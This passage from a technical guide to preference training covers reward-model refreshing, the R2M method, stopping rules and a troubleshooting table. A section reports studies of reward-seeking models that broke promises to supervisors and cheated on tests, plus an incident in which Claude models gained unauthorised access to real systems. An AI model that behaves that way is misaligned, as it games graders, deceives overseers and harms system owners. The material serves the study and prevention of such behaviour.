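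Continuing from the last policy or a blend also weakens the KL penalty, because the penalty measures drift only from the start of the current round. Three rounds can each stay within their KL limit while the policy moves far from the original SFT model. A team that continues this way should also log KL divergence from that model.

The gains shrank after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. These results come from very small models and a simulated labeller with consistent preferences, so a large model may need a different number of rounds. Like Gao's experiments, the simulation leaves out labellers' own biases. If people prefer flattery, the reward model will learn from new comparisons to reward the latest forms of flattery.

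### Updating the reward model without new labels

New labels are expensive, so Huang and colleagues developed R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step without new labels. It relies on their finding that the policy's hidden states carry information about preferences. In the policy's later layers, pairs of answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than pairs with different labels.

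An ordinary reward model scores an answer using a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and answer. R2M adds an attention module that forms a second summary from relevant information in the policy's hidden states for the same answer. It then scores the answer using a weighted mix of the two summaries. The weight is all on the original summary at first and is evenly split midway through training.

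After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and treats them as a preference pair. It trains only the attention module and the final scoring layer, which adds little computation. The loss combines the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a term that favours a sharper contrast within each group of answers.

The table compares ways of handling the reward model under RLOO, a policy-gradient method that subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt:

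| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training (SFT model) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Extra training on labelled pairs beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated during the run | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updating | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both tasks, and its Llama answers were shorter than those from the run with a frozen reward model. But on summaries, simply updating the scoring layer with the reward model's own labels gave a worse result than leaving it frozen, so frequent updating does not by itself improve results.

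The method's weak point is its labels, which come from the reward model rather than from people. If that model wrongly gives an apologetic answer its top score, training on the new pair makes it score apologies even higher. Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% with the original reward model to 78.6% after the Llama run, so the updates did more than reinforce old mistakes. However, those pairs contain other models' answers, so accuracy on them is little help in detecting new behaviours that the policy developed during training.

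The contrast term divides the gaps between rewards by the group's standard deviation, so making every gap ten times larger leaves the term unchanged. It favours a particular spacing, with one answer far above the rest, although Huang and colleagues say that it enlarges the gaps. If the top two answers are equally good, that spacing turns noise into a preference. R2M may be useful for adapting a reward model between rounds of human labelling, but a run that uses it still needs a held-out judge.

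### What a run on fixed pairs gives up

A one-stage run on fixed preference pairs can't use either kind of refresh, because it samples no answers. Adding data halfway through would also mix comparisons from earlier models with comparisons from the current policy, and the run's learning rate and weights suit only the comparisons from earlier models.

A designer can recover much of the benefit by holding back part of the labelling budget, perhaps half, from the first run. The designer then samples pairs from a promising checkpoint, has people label them, and trains again from the original starting point on all the comparisons. Wolf and colleagues' results for iterated RLHF favour this restart over continuing from the first policy, although they tested PPO with a separate reward model, not direct preference losses. The second run repeats all the training computation. For a one-stage design,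 that includes relearning how to answer, which a staged design avoids by reusing its SFT model.

A one-stage run has a single stopping point, so stopping early to avoid over-optimisation also ends the imitation, whereas staged training lets the designer finish imitation first and then stop preference training early. If the held-out judge's score peaks in a one-stage run while the SFT loss on unseen examples is still falling, it is better to rerun with a lower λ, or with the preference term introduced later, than to stop early.

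### Traits that scores can miss

The signals described so far are all based on the answers a model gives, so they can't show whether it would answer differently if it believed something else would earn a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike.

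To separate them, the team fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The difference in their behaviour measures how much the model follows the grader. The team put the preferences in training documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

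They applied this to checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its capabilities, in a run without safety training. At a late checkpoint, the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations of style preferences, such as using double quotes, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while its choices between other authorities changed much less.

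As a side effect, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate at the early checkpoint, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. Training a model to cheat on tests also increased its shift towards the grader's preference. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version and 86 for one trained to cheat.

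The finding may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. Both results could be right, since the project used a different model and training run.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about being tested that researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model believed it was in an alignment evaluation.

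Other traits appear only in particular settings. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured cybersecurity evaluation left the models connected to the internet. For the test, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Average scores on chat prompts would probably not have revealed that willingness.

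A designer who knows which traits to worry about can estimate whether training favours them. Suppose a share q of the policy's answers have a trait, and those answers earn g more reward on average than the others to the same prompt. By the covariance rule, the trait's share initially grows in proportion to

q(1 − q) × g.

If 10% of answers contain an apology and those answers earn 0.5 more reward on average, the covariance between containing an apology and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. When half the answers contain one, the covariance is 0.125, nearly three times as large. The designer can calculate it while the trait is still rare, using answers the run has already sampled and scored. It covers only direct selection by the reward. In a real network, a trait can also spread because it shares parameters with something else that training rewards.

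*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a fuller framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to find which pressures make bad traits more common, so that developers can address them. The team tested the framework on several models and training pipelines.

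Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic graders, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to preference training. A policy trained by reinforcement learning gets a score for each of its own attempts, and a capable one can learn what the grader checks. A policy trained on fixed pairs gets no score for anything it writes, so it has less opportunity to learn about a grader. RLHF with a learned reward model is closer to reinforcement learning on graded tasks. The reward model is also easier to exploit, because a style that raises its score may work on almost every prompt. Testing for specific traits is useful in all of these settings. For preference training, the GPT-4o update is more direct evidence than the o3 results.

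### A stopping rule

The rule works best if the team writes it down before the run, when nobody is yet attached to a checkpoint.

1. **Set the limits.** Choose a KL budget below the peak that the pilot run suggests, and a maximum rate for each serious failure, such as complying with dangerous requests. A one-stage run should measure its drift against a matching run with λ = 0.
2. **Test at regular intervals.** Score each saved checkpoint with the held-out judge on the same prompts, and log length, diversity and the failure rates. Keep the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers in the same log.
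3. **Stop** when the run reaches its KL budget, when a failure rate is clearly above its limit, or when three tests in a row bring no improvement in the held-out score while the proxy reward keeps rising.
4. **Choose the earliest good checkpoint.** Among those within the failure limits, take the first whose held-out score is within one standard error of the best. Quality changes slowly near its peak, so this gives up little and leaves a margin against errors that the judge shares with the proxy.
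5. **Confirm with people.** Compare that checkpoint blind with the starting model and with the current release, on new prompts, and let experienced testers use it freely. If they prefer the older model or report something odd, find the cause before trying another checkpoint.

Stopping after three tests without improvement is a compromise. A limit of one would end many runs because of noise, while a limit of ten could use up the margin below the peak. A team with a noisy judge should use more prompts before it raises the limit.

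| Symptom | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence grows much faster than in the pilot | Learning rate too high or penalty too weak | Return to the last good checkpoint and lower the learning rate |
| Answers get longer and the length-controlled win rate is flat | The reward favours length | Compare answers of similar length, then correct the reward or add pairs where the shorter answer is better |
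| Open-ended answers start to look alike | The policy has settled on a few high-scoring habits | Restart from the SFT model or an early checkpoint |
| Proxy reward rises and the held-out score falls | Over-optimisation of the proxy | Stop, label new pairs from the current policy and retrain the reward model |
| Both reward models' scores rise but people prefer an earlier checkpoint | An error shared by both, often from the labels | Change the labelling instructions or the labellers before collecting more data |
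| A monitor used in the reward stops finding violations | The behaviour has stopped, or the monitor misses it | Check samples with a monitor that training has never used |
| Scores are good but testers are uneasy | A trait that no evaluation measures | Delay the release and write a test for the trait |
| Behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader | Reward-seeking | Test earlier checkpoints, and look for tasks where the grader rewards something the developers don't want |
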